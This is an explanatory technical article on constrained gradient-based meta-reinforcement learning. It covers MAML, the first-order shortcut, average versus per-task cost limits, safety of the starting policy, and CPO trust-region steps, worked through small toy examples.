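# Constrained gradient-based meta-learning: keeping a policy within a cost limit while it adapts to a new task

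## Adapting by gradient steps under a cost limit

Constrained gradient-based meta-learning is a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Its methods train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on many related problems, so that a few small corrections will fit the policy to a new problem from the same family. They are "constrained" because some measure of harm, wear or risk must stay below a limit during those corrections.

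*Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a kitchen robot. The robot trains across many kitchen layouts, then arrives in a customer's kitchen it has never seen. It should adapt with little practice and without injuring anyone while adapting.

Research usually separates training from testing. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) describe training in a simulator, where breaking the cost limit harms nobody and the number of tasks is unlimited, and testing in the real world, where the policy faces one unknown task and can learn about it only by acting. Adapting quickly makes testing somewhat safer, since fewer real trials mean fewer chances to cause damage. But most of the difficulty arises because the gradient step that raises reward fastest may also raise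 cost.

### Rewards, costs and the limit

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a sequential decision problem. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state for every state and action. A reward function $r$ attaches a number to each step. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and one run of the policy through the problem is an episode. The usual objective is the expected discounted reward

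$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c$ and a cost limit $d$. Expected cost has the same form as expected reward, with $c$ in the place of $r$:

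$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) call a policy feasible if it satisfies this inequality, and define the problem as finding the feasible policy with the highest $J_R$. Their definition allows several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough here. Ni and Kamgarpour instead require a quantity to total at least zero, which is equivalent after a change of sign and a shift by $d$.

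The limit applies to the expected cost, so a feasible policy can still have an occasional high-cost episode, provided the average stays within the limit. The limit is also separate from the reward, so a policy that exceeds it is infeasible no matter how high its reward is.

In meta-learning, each task is one such decision problem, drawn from a distribution of related ones. Daaboul and colleagues vary the rewards and costs between tasks but keep the transition probabilities fixed. Ni and Kamgarpour let the transition probabilities vary too, giving surface friction and joint damping as examples of what might change.

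A very small case will be useful throughout. Each episode consists of a single choice between two actions, "fast" and "slow". Fast earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost $c$; slow earns nothing and costs nothing. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and picks fast with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

The cost limit is 0.2. The two tasks differ only in the cost of going fast, which is $c=0.25$ in task A and $c=1$ in task B. For example, a cart could be carrying glasses across a dry floor in A and a wet floor in B.

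Expected reward is $p$ in both tasks. Expected cost is $0.25p$ in A and $p$ in B, so the limit allows $p$ up to 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. Since reward rises with $p$, these values give the best safe policy for each task.

### Policy gradients and advantages

Most modern policies are neural networks with thousands of parameters or more, which $\theta$ then stands for collectively. The policy gradient $\nabla_\theta J_R(\theta)$ is the direction in parameter space along which expected reward rises fastest. A program cannot compute it by differentiating the environment, because it has no formula for the environment's dynamics. It can estimate the gradient from episodes, though, by making each action more or less likely according to how well the action turned out:

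$$\nabla_\theta J_R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A_R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $A_R$ is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in a given state. It is defined as $A_R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ onward under the current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the program takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. The cost advantage $A_C$ is defined the same way, with cost in place of reward, so a positive value means the action is expected to incur more cost than the policy's average.

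At $p=0.2$ in the fast/slow example, the average reward is 0.2, so fast has an advantage of 0.8 and slow has an advantage of −0.2. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p=0.8$ for fast and $-p=-0.2$ for slow. Multiplying each action's probability, advantage and derivative, then adding the two products, gives a reward gradient of $0.2\times0.8\times0.8+0.8\times0.2\times0.2=0.16$. Differentiating $p$ directly gives the same result, $p(1-p)=0.16$. The cost gradient is $c$ times as large, which is 0.04 in task A and 0.16 in task B.

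A gradient step adds a multiple of this direction to the parameters, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J_R(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Achiam and colleagues describe the step as maximizing a linear approximation of $J_R$, taken around the current parameters, within a small distance of them. The approximation is good close to the current parameters but can be badly wrong farther away.

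Advantages also make it possible to compare two policies. Achiam and colleagues start from an identity for the gap in expected reward between an old policy and a new one:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\big[J_R(\pi_{\text{new}})-J_R(\pi_{\text{old}})\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[A_R^{\text{old}}(s,a)\big].$$

The advantage on the right belongs to the old policy. The expectation runs over the states the new policy visits, with later visits discounted, and over the actions it takes there. The identity is exact, but it requires states from the new policy, which has not been run yet. The usual remedy is to use the old policy's states instead. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, the resulting substitute for $J_R$ has the same value and gradient as $J_R$ at the current policy, which justifies the exchange. Constrained trust-region steps depend on this property, which also holds for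 cost.

### How MAML trains a starting policy

Ordinary training begins from random parameters and may need a very large number of episodes. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looks for parameters from which one or a few gradient steps go a long way. For reinforcement learning it repeats five steps:

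1. Draw a batch of tasks from the distribution.
2. In each task $i$, run the starting policy $\theta$ for a small number of episodes.
3. Estimate the policy gradient from those episodes and take a step to adapted parameters, $\phi_i=\theta+\alpha\nabla J_{R,i}(\theta)$.
4. Run the adapted policy $\phi_i$ in the same task for a fresh set of episodes.
5. Change $\theta$ in the direction that raises the reward of the *adapted* policies, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i J_{R,i}(\phi_i)$.

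Steps 2 and 3 make up the inner loop, which fits the policy to one task. The outer loop, steps 4 and 5, changes the starting policy based on how well its adapted versions perform. (Finn and colleagues minimize a loss, the negative of reward, so their signs are reversed.) The outer loop does not take into account how well the starting policy performs before it adapts. A starting policy that does poorly in every task can still be excellent if one step from it reaches a good policy.

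When the inner loop takes several steps, each one needs new episodes from the latest policy, because a policy gradient is valid only for the policy that produced the data. Four inner steps therefore require four batches of episodes, one from the starting policy and three from partly adapted policies. This matters for the constrained problem because all four batches incur real cost if the task is real.

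Finn and colleagues tested MAML on simulated control problems with no cost limit. In one, a point had to move to a goal in a unit square, and the goal changed between tasks. They trained for performance after one gradient step computed from 20 episodes, then tested with up to four steps. In others, a simulated two-dimensional cheetah and a four-legged "ant" had to run at a given speed or in a given direction, with 20 or 40 episodes per step. Policies that started from MAML's parameters adapted well after one step and kept improving with more. A policy pretrained on all the tasks together and then fine-tuned did much worse, in some cases worse than one that started from random parameters.

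Step 5 is the hard one to compute. The adapted parameters $\phi_i$ depend on $\theta$, so the chain rule brings in a second factor:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{R,i}(\phi_i)=\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2J_{R,i}(\theta)\big)\,\nabla J_{R,i}(\phi_i).$$

The right factor is an ordinary policy gradient, taken at the adapted policy. The left factor is the Jacobian of the inner step, a matrix that describes how the adapted parameters change with the starting parameters. Its identity part $I$ means that shifting the starting parameters would shift the adapted parameters by the same amount if the gradient stayed the same. The Hessian $\nabla^2J_{R,i}$, the matrix of second derivatives, enters because the gradient also changes with the starting parameters, which changes the inner step. With several inner steps, the Jacobian becomes a product with one such factor per step, as Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) derive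 in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*.

In the fast/slow example, with a starting value of $p=0.2$ and a step size of 5, the gradient is 0.16, so the inner step adds 0.8 to $\theta$ and raises $p$ to about 0.36. The second derivative at the start is $p(1-p)(1-2p)=0.096$, which makes the Jacobian $1+5\times0.096=1.48$. The gradient at the adapted policy is about 0.23, so the outer gradient is about $1.48\times0.23=0.34$.

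For a network with $D$ parameters, the Hessian has $D^2$ entries, too many to write out. *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes the usual workaround, which is to compute only the product of the Hessian with the gradient vector, without forming the full matrix. The Hessian still has to be estimated from sampled episodes, just like the gradient, and errors in the estimate carry over into the outer update.

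### The first-order shortcut

Finn and colleagues also tried leaving out the Hessian. This version, first-order MAML, replaces the Jacobian with the identity, so the outer loop updates the starting policy with the gradient computed at the adapted policy. In the fast/slow example, the full calculation gives a gradient of 0.34. First-order MAML gives 0.23, which has the right direction but is about a third too small.

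Leaving out the second derivatives made almost no difference to accuracy on a standard image-classification benchmark. With one example per class, accuracy was 48.07%, against 48.70% for full MAML. With five, it was 63.15% against 63.11%. Network computation ran about 33% faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that the kind of network they used is nearly linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives close to zero.

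Nichol and colleagues expand the updates of full and first-order MAML for small step sizes and find the same two terms in each. One lowers the average loss over all tasks. The other makes gradients from different batches of the same task agree, so that a step on one batch also helps on the next. First-order MAML gives the second term half the weight that full MAML gives it. This explains why the first-order shortcut can work, but the analysis and tests concern supervised learning, where the data do not depend on the policy.

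More data does not eliminate the shortcut's error. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) splits the bound on this error into two parts. The sampling part shrinks as the inner loop collects more episodes. The other part comes from estimating the wrong quantity. It is proportional to the step size, a bound on the curvature and a bound on the gradient, and does not depend on the number of episodes. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) also calls the bias irreducible.

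In unconstrained problems, this loss of accuracy may be worth the gain in speed. It is more questionable under a cost limit, because the outer loop must also predict how a change in the starting policy will alter cost after adaptation, and that prediction uses the same Jacobian. An error that only slows improvement in reward could, when it affects the cost prediction, leave the adapted policies above the limit.

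### What reward-only adaptation does to cost

Nothing in MAML as described so far refers to cost. The fast/slow example shows how quickly that becomes a problem. Tasks A and B have the same reward, so the inner loop produces exactly the same sequence of policies in both. Starting from $p=0.2$, which is safe in both tasks, and taking steps of size 5:

| Inner steps taken | Probability of fast | Expected cost in A | Expected cost in B |
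|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

After one step, the policy is within the cost limit of 0.2 in A but well over it in B. By the third step, it exceeds the limit in A too.

A smaller step would still break B's limit, because the starting policy is already at that limit and any increase in $p$ exceeds it. With a step size of 0.5, $p$ still ends at about 0.21. Starting from a lower $p$ only delays the violation. From $p\approx0.126$, one step of size 5 reaches B's limit exactly, and a second would exceed it. After that first step, task A's reward is only 0.2, a quarter of what it could safely be.

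The outer loop makes matters worse because it maximizes reward after adaptation, and in both tasks a higher starting $p$ increases that reward. The gradient averaged over the two tasks is 0.34, and one outer step of size 1 along it moves the starting policy from 0.2 to about 0.26. The policy is then unsafe in B before it adapts at all.

A single episode in which the policy goes fast shows whether the cost is 0.25 or 1, which identifies the task. The reward-only update ignores this observation. Realistic tasks have noisier costs and many more states, so the cost is harder to estimate, but the update has the same fault.

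Simulated robots show the same pattern. In *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, Cho and Sun (2023) compared several methods, including trust region policy optimization, which they used to optimize reward alone. Their agents earned reward for running in circles inside a safe region, or for touching the correct button without hitting the others or nearby hazards. The reward-only method consistently reached high reward but exceeded the cost limit by a large margin. Three random seeds per method are thin evidence for fine comparisons, but hardly anyone would dispute this result, because the method's updates ignore cost.

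### The constrained two-level problem

The remedy is to put cost into both loops. Write $J_{R,i}$ and $J_{C,i}$ for expected reward and cost in task $i$, and $d_i$ for that task's limit. The inner loop now looks for adapted parameters that solve, at least approximately,

$$\phi_i(\theta)\approx\arg\max_{\phi}\;J_{R,i}(\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C,i}(\phi)\le d_i,$$

starting from $\theta$ and taking only a few steps. Different methods handle the inner constraint differently. Some limit how far each step may move and include a linear estimate of cost, and others subtract cost from reward with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier.

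The outer loop chooses the starting policy:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_i\big[J_{R,i}(\phi_i(\theta))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_i\big[J_{C,i}(\phi_i(\theta))-d_i\big]\le 0.$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_i$ is over the task distribution. Daaboul and colleagues state the outer problem in this form, and Cho and Sun use a closely related one that averages reward and cost advantages over a sample of tasks.

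The Jacobian $d\phi_i/d\theta$ now appears in the gradients of both the objective and the constraint. It is also harder to compute, because $\phi_i$ is now the output of a constrained optimization and a small change in $\theta$ can alter which constraints limit the step. The formula $I+\alpha\nabla^2J_{R,i}$ applies only to a plain gradient step.

The outer constraint as written averages cost over tasks, and it covers only the policies that come out of the inner loop. It leaves out the starting policy, which has to run first in every new task. Daaboul and colleagues therefore add a second condition in the version of the problem that they solve in practice:

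$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[J_{C,i}(\theta)-d_i\big]\le 0.$$

They do so partly to make up for the safety information that the first-order shortcut discards. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, put their outer constraint on the starting policy as well, but task by task:

$$J_{C,i}(\theta)\le d_i+\delta\quad\text{for every task } i,$$

where $\delta$ is an allowance that can be zero. In the fast/slow example, with $\delta=0$, this keeps the starting policy at or below $p=0.2$, since task B permits nothing higher, and leaves it to the inner loop to find the way from there to 0.8 in task A.

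## What "safe during adaptation" can mean

Papers on constrained meta-learning use "safe" to mean either that a constraint holds on average over tasks, like the condition Daaboul and colleagues put on the starting policy, or that a separate limit holds in every task, as in Xu and Zhu. Ni and Kamgarpour divide earlier work in the same way. They classify the methods of Cho and Sun and of Khattar, Ding and colleagues (*A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) as satisfying constraints in expectation, while Xu and Zhu's satisfies them uniformly across tasks.

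Methods described as "safe during adaptation" can guarantee different things. A guarantee may cover only the final policy or every policy run during adaptation. It may limit the expected cost or the cost of each episode, and it may hold with certainty or only with high probability.

### An average over tasks, or a limit in each

An average-task constraint requires that cost, averaged over tasks, stay within the limit. An every-task constraint requires this in each task separately. In the fast/slow example, suppose tasks A and B are equally common and the same policy runs in both. Its average cost is

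$$\frac{0.25p+p}{2}=0.625p,$$

which reaches the limit of 0.2 at $p=0.32$. That policy meets the average-task constraint exactly. Its cost is 0.08 in A and 0.32 in B, so it exceeds B's limit by 60%. The every-task constraint would stop it at $p=0.2$.

The gap grows as the dangerous task becomes rarer. If one task in ten is like B, the average-task constraint allows $p$ up to about 0.62, and at that value the cost in B is three times the limit.

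Keeping the average cost within the limit still restricts how many tasks can far exceed it. Costs are never negative here, so at most half of the tasks can cost twice the limit or more, since otherwise those tasks alone would push the average over the limit. A company that runs a thousand kitchen robots and pays for the total damage might accept that guarantee, but the household with the dangerous kitchen probably would not.

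The two constraints still differ when adaptation allows a different policy in each task. If $p$ can be chosen freely in each task and only the average cost is limited, the best choice is $p=1$ in A and $p=0.15$ in B. The average cost is again 0.2, and the average reward is 0.575, against 0.5 for the best policies that respect both limits. Now A is the task over its limit, with a cost of 0.25, because each unit of cost yields more reward there. Cho and Sun's inner loop counteracts this by applying each task's own limit.

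A paper's prose can suggest a stronger constraint than its formulas impose. Cho and Sun describe their outer update as finding the intersection of the tasks' constraint sets, and Daaboul and colleagues describe a starting policy that complies with all constraints, but the outer constraints in both papers are averages.

Khattar and colleagues take the average over time. Their tasks arrive one after another, and they measure safety after $T$ tasks by

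$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[J_{C,t}(\hat\pi_t)\big]-d_t\Big),$$

where $\hat\pi_t$ is the policy that the inner loop returns in task $t$. Because the terms keep their signs, room left over in one task cancels an excess in another. Ten early tasks that each exceed the limit by 0.5 leave no trace in the total if the next ninety stay about 0.056 below it. Counting only the excesses would close this loophole. At $p=0.32$ in the fast/slow example, the signed average is zero, while the average excess is 0.06.

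The same distinction matters when reading experiments. Khattar and colleagues plot cost against a limit, with results averaged over tasks, so their plots cannot show whether a particular task went over. Xu and Zhu plot the highest cost among their test tasks. This is the figure needed to support a claim about every task, although it covers only the tasks they sampled.

### Which policies the limit covers

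An inner loop of $K$ steps involves $K+1$ policies: the starting policy, $K-1$ partly adapted ones, and the final one. Cho and Sun use five inner steps, which gives six policies, and any of them can do damage in a real task.

Suppose an inner loop does learn about costs, and in task B it lowers the probability of going fast from 0.6 to 0.4, then 0.25, then 0.15. The final policy is safe, so a guarantee about it would be true, but the three policies that collected the data all exceeded the limit of 0.2, the first by a factor of three. Ni and Kamgarpour make this objection to Cho and Sun's work, which they read as guaranteeing a safe adapted policy but not addressing safety while the program is still exploring the test task.

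Other guarantees cover a policy picked at random from those that ran, or a mixture of them, because convergence proofs usually average errors over many iterations. The average may leave out some of the policies. *CRPO* (2020) presents the single-task algorithm that Khattar and colleagues use as their inner loop, which takes a step to increase reward when the cost limit holds and a step to reduce cost when it doesn't. Its proof adds up the shortfall in reward only over the iterations that took a reward step.

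Ni and Kamgarpour define a mixture as drawing one policy from a list with fixed probabilities and following it from then on. The mixture's expected cost is the average of its members' expected costs, weighted by those probabilities. If every member meets the cost limit, so does the mixture, but a mixture can also meet the limit when some of its members do not. For example, if the limit is 0.2 and five policies have expected costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, an equal mixture has an expected cost of exactly 0.2 and is feasible, although the last policy's expected cost is three times the limit.

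The strictest version requires the starting policy and every adapted policy to meet the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour call this safe exploration, and Xu and Zhu call it anytime safety. The guarantee still depends on what counts as a policy, because Ni and Kamgarpour run mixtures of a safe policy and a less cautious one that may break the limit if run alone. In task B, a mixture that chooses the always-slow policy with probability 0.8 and the always-fast policy with probability 0.2 has an expected cost of 0.2. This mixture is feasible, but in one draw out of five the program follows a policy whose cost is 1.

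### Expected cost and the cost of one episode

A limit on expected cost allows such episodes by design. In task B at $p=0.2$, the policy goes fast in one episode out of five on average, at a cost of 1, and the other episodes cost 0. If the program collects 20 episodes for a gradient step, the probability that it goes fast at least once is about 99%. In task A, the best safe policy goes fast with probability 0.8, at a cost of 0.25 each time, so four episodes in five exceed the limit of 0.2 even though the average cost equals it.

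Whether a limit on average cost is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. An average describes wear on a joint well because wear accumulates, but it is less suitable for injuries because it can be low even when someone is hurt.

Discounting loosens the limit further in long episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 200 adds about 13% of its value to the total. A policy that incurs most of its cost late can therefore satisfy a limit that it would exceed if every step counted equally.

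Some work defines safety by the probability of a violation. In *MESA* (2021), which concerns safe adaptation from recorded data, a state either violates the constraint or does not, and a violation ends the episode. An episode can therefore contain at most one violation, so the expected cost without discounting is the probability that a violation occurs. This makes the limit easier to interpret, since a threshold of 0.01 means that one episode in a hundred may end in a violation.

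Xu and Zhu's anytime safety limits the expected cost of each policy. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*, which deals with physical agents such as mobile robots, uses the similar term "all-time safety" for a different requirement. It masks the policy so that unsafe actions become very improbable. Those small probabilities can still add up over an episode. If a robot takes an unsafe action with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 1,000 steps is about 63%.

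### Exact values and estimates

All of these definitions refer to the true expected cost, which is unknown in a new task. Some theorems avoid this problem by assumption. Khattar and colleagues' single-task bound assumes that the inner loop has exact action values ($Q$ above). Even then, the bound allows the returned policy to exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the number of inner steps grows. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that Xu and Zhu's guarantee of safe exploration likewise assumes knowledge of the test task.

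Cost estimates from a few episodes are unreliable. A policy that goes fast with probability 0.3 in task B is well over the limit, but in 20 episodes it has a 24% chance of going fast four times or fewer, which would make its measured cost look acceptable. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean, gives a sufficient number of episodes. If the cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1, about 600 episodes are enough to establish with 95% confidence that a policy's true cost is at most 0.05 above its measured cost. To make the same claim for six policies at once, each needs about 960. Finn and colleagues' tests used far fewer, with only 20 or 40 episodes per step.

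Few-episode guarantees must therefore rely on what the program learned in training. In the fast/slow example, one fast episode is enough only because training has already narrowed the task to A or B. Ni and Kamgarpour use training knowledge in this way to guarantee safe exploration with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number chosen in advance. Part of $\delta$ allows for misleading data from the test task, and part allows for rare tasks unlike any in the training set, so an every-task guarantee of this kind applies to nearly every task.

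### When one starting policy can be safe everywhere

The starting policy is a special case among the $K+1$. Every later policy can depend on data from the task, but the starting policy collects the first batch before the program has observed anything there. The same policy must therefore run in all tasks. To be safe in each of them, it must lie in the intersection of their feasible sets,

$$\bigcap_i\big\{\pi : J_{C,i}(\pi)\le d_i\big\},$$

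and this intersection may be empty.

In the fast/slow example, a policy that is safe in both tasks is easy to find because the feasible sets are nested. Every policy that is safe in B is also safe in A, so it is enough to meet the limit in B. Ni and Kamgarpour's gridworld has the same structure. Its tasks differ only in how often a random move replaces the intended one, and a policy that meets the limit at the highest noise level also meets it at every lower level. Ni and Kamgarpour can therefore compute the best policy for the noisiest task and start from it in every task.

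Nesting fails when an action that is safe in one task is dangerous in another. Suppose each episode consists of a single choice between going left, going right and waiting. Going left or right earns a reward of 1, and waiting earns 0. Going left incurs a cost of 1 in task L, and going right incurs a cost of 1 in task R. All other costs are 0.

Each task alone is trivial, since the program should always take the direction that has no cost and collect a reward of 1. But a starting policy that goes left with probability $l$ and right with probability $r$ has an expected cost of $l$ in task L and $r$ in task R. With a limit of 0.1, neither probability may exceed 0.1. On average, the program can try each side in at most one episode out of ten and must wait in at least eight.

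Without the option of waiting, no common safe start would exist, even though each task has a safe policy of its own. The two probabilities would have to add up to 1, so at least one would be 0.5 or more. The average-task constraint would not help, because every such policy would have an average cost of exactly 0.5.

Ni and Kamgarpour assume that a common safe policy exists, meaning one policy whose cost stays below the limit in every task by at least some positive margin $\xi$. Their example is a driving policy that avoids every collision in every task. The assumption is mild where doing nothing is safe, as with a parked car. It is much less obvious for a car already moving in traffic or an aircraft in flight.

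Daaboul and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting constraints make it hard to find a starting policy that is safe for every task. They therefore replace the separate costs and limits with one cost and one limit shared by all tasks, and give the example of a robot that must not twist its joints too far. A shared constraint suits damage a robot can do to itself in any task, but it does not resolve a conflict like the one between L and R, where the dangerous direction changes with the task.

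### What a strict start costs

Waiting reveals nothing about which task the program is in, whereas a single move in either direction settles it. If left costs 1, the task is L, and if left is free, the task is R. A cost limit on the starting policy therefore also limits how fast the program can learn. With both directions at the maximum probability that the limit allows:

| Cost limit | Probability of each direction | Average number of episodes until the first move | Chance that 20 episodes contain no move |
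|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 | 67% |
| 0 | 0 | never | 100% |

A stricter limit delays the discovery but does not reduce its expected cost. The first move is equally likely to be left or right whenever it happens, so its expected cost is 0.5. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 spreads that cost over ten times as many episodes. If each robot in a family has only a few episodes, most of them will finish adaptation without learning anything.

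A limit of 0 eliminates the expected cost, but it also makes adaptation impossible. Moving left or right would risk exceeding the limit in one of the two tasks, so the program can only wait, and waiting produces the same data in both. Any update rule must then treat L and R alike, however many steps it takes and however long the meta-training lasted. The program waits forever and earns nothing, even though each task has a policy that earns 1 at zero cost.

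This depends on the policy having no safe way to tell which side is dangerous. If a camera showed it, the policy could choose the other side from the first episode, and a zero limit would not lower its reward. A strict limit at the start lowers reward much only when the policy has to take risky actions to get information.

Some theory rules out the strictest requirement on the starting policy. Khattar and colleagues require the starting policy to give every action in every state at least a fixed positive probability. They need this because their bound contains the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the starting policy, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is infinite if the starting policy never takes an action that the optimal policy uses. In the left/right example, such a starting policy always has a positive cost in both tasks. It can satisfy a limit of 0.1 if the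 required probability is small enough, but never a limit of 0. This is consistent with their guarantee, which covers only the policy that the inner loop returns.

Ni and Kamgarpour's assumption also excludes the zero limit here, since waiting has a cost of exactly 0 and leaves no margin below the limit. A positive margin $\xi$ leaves room to try something riskier. They prove that, for the hardest families of tasks, the number of samples any algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal feasible policy grows at least as $1/\xi^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the margin therefore roughly quadruples this lower bound.

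In Xu and Zhu's theorem, guaranteeing safety means giving up some reward. If the starting policy must meet every limit exactly, the adapted policy is also safe, but the theorem compares its reward only with that of the best policy under a tighter limit. If the starting policy may exceed the limits by a certain allowance, the theorem compares the adapted policy's reward with the true optimum, but the adapted policy may exceed the limit by as much as that allowance.

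## The trust-region step and its bound on cost

The inner loop needs an update that raises reward without pushing cost past the limit. Achiam and colleagues designed such an update, constrained policy optimization (CPO), for training neural-network policies on a single task. Cho and Sun's inner loop applies several CPO updates in a row, each using fresh episodes from the new task. CPO predicts how a change in the parameters will affect reward and cost, and keeps the change small enough for the prediction to be roughly right.

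### Predicting cost from the old policy's episodes

CPO applies the identity for the gap between two policies to cost, with the old policy's states in place of the new policy's. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$, the resulting surrogate for expected cost is

$$L_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big],$$

where $A_C$ is the old policy's cost advantage and later visits are discounted. The actions in the data also come from the old policy, so the program weights each one by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take it.

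A two-step example shows how the surrogate can misestimate cost. Suppose a cart enters a wet corridor with probability 0.3 and, once inside, drives fast with probability 0.3, which incurs a cost of 1. Its expected cost is 0.09, ignoring discounting. A new policy raises both probabilities to 0.4, so the true expected cost becomes 0.16. The surrogate gives 0.15 because it weights the increase in fast driving by how often the old policy entered the corridor. The error of 0.01 is the product of the two changes in probability. If both probabilities rise by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the error falls to 0.0001.

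Small changes therefore make the surrogate accurate, and CPO enforces them with a trust region. The new policy must solve

$$\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_R(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_C(\pi')\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, and $\bar D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the old policy's states. Measuring the change in probabilities makes more sense than measuring it in parameters, because the same parameter change can shift the probabilities by very different amounts. In the fast/slow example, adding 1 to $\theta$ raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.73, but only from 0.01 to 0.027.

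### The local problem and its solution

For a neural network even this problem is too hard to solve directly, so CPO approximates it again. Let $x$ be the change in the parameters, $g$ and $b$ the gradients of reward and cost, and $u=J_C(\pi)-d$ the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit (negative if it has room to spare). CPO replaces the objective and the cost constraint with straight-line approximations. It cannot do the same for the KL divergence, whose value and gradient are both zero at the current policy, so it uses the second-order term:

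$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad u+b^\top x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12 x^\top H x\le\delta.$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian of the KL divergence, also known as the Fisher information matrix.

The vector $x$ has one entry per parameter, often thousands. But the problem is convex, and when it has a solution the program can find it through the dual problem, which has only two unknowns: a multiplier $\lambda$ for the trust region and a multiplier $\nu$ for the cost limit. The step is then

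$$x=\frac1\lambda\,H^{-1}(g-\nu b).$$

With a single cost limit, Achiam and colleagues give both multipliers in closed form. Write $q=g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r=g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^\top H^{-1}b$. If the best reward step within the trust region already meets the linearized limit, then $\nu=0$ and $\lambda=\sqrt{q/2\delta}$, and the update ignores cost. If that step would exceed the limit, but other steps in the region would not, both constraints generally bind, and

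$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-u^2/s}},\qquad \nu=\frac{r+\lambda u}{s}.$$

When a policy is exactly at its cost limit, $u=0$ and $\nu=r/s$. Subtracting $\nu b$ then removes only the part of the reward step that would raise cost to first order, so the policy moves along the boundary of the feasible set.

CPO computes $\nu$ from scratch at every update, whereas the usual Lagrangian methods adjust a multiplier gradually from one update to the next. A fixed weight on cost can fail badly. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated ant robot to run in a circle, a weight of 1 led to policies with very high costs, while a weight of 5 led to policies that avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

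CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ from products of $H$ with vectors, because inverting $H$ would be impractical for a network with thousands of parameters.

### When no step in the region meets the limit

A policy can be so far over the limit that no step within the trust region brings the linearized cost back down to it. The largest reduction available is $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, so this happens when $u>\sqrt{2\delta s}$. CPO then drops reward from the problem and takes the recovery step

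$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which reduces the linearized cost as much as the region permits.

In task B of the fast/slow example, where going fast costs 1 and the limit is 0.2, one reward-only step took the policy to $p=0.36$. With $\delta=0.01$, two recovery steps lower $p$ to 0.295 and then 0.235. The limit is close enough for an ordinary CPO step only after these two steps, and that step ends at 0.202. The policies at 0.36, 0.295 and 0.235 all exceed the limit while they collect data. An inner loop that starts from an unsafe policy may therefore use most of its few steps to return to safety.

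Recovery steps also fall outside CPO's worst-case bound, which assumes that the update meets the surrogate limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* adds a constraint on the probability of a high-cost episode and extends the recovery step to both constraints. Its worst-case bounds also apply only to ordinary updates.

### Two steps in task B

Now suppose the policy starts in task B at $p=0.1$, where the cost is 0.1 below the limit and both gradients equal $p(1-p)=0.09$. Without a trust region, the linearized constraint $-0.1+0.09x\le0$ permits a step of $x=1.11$, which brings the linear estimate of the cost to the limit. But the probability curve bends upwards here, so the actual cost after the step is 0.252, a quarter more than the limit.

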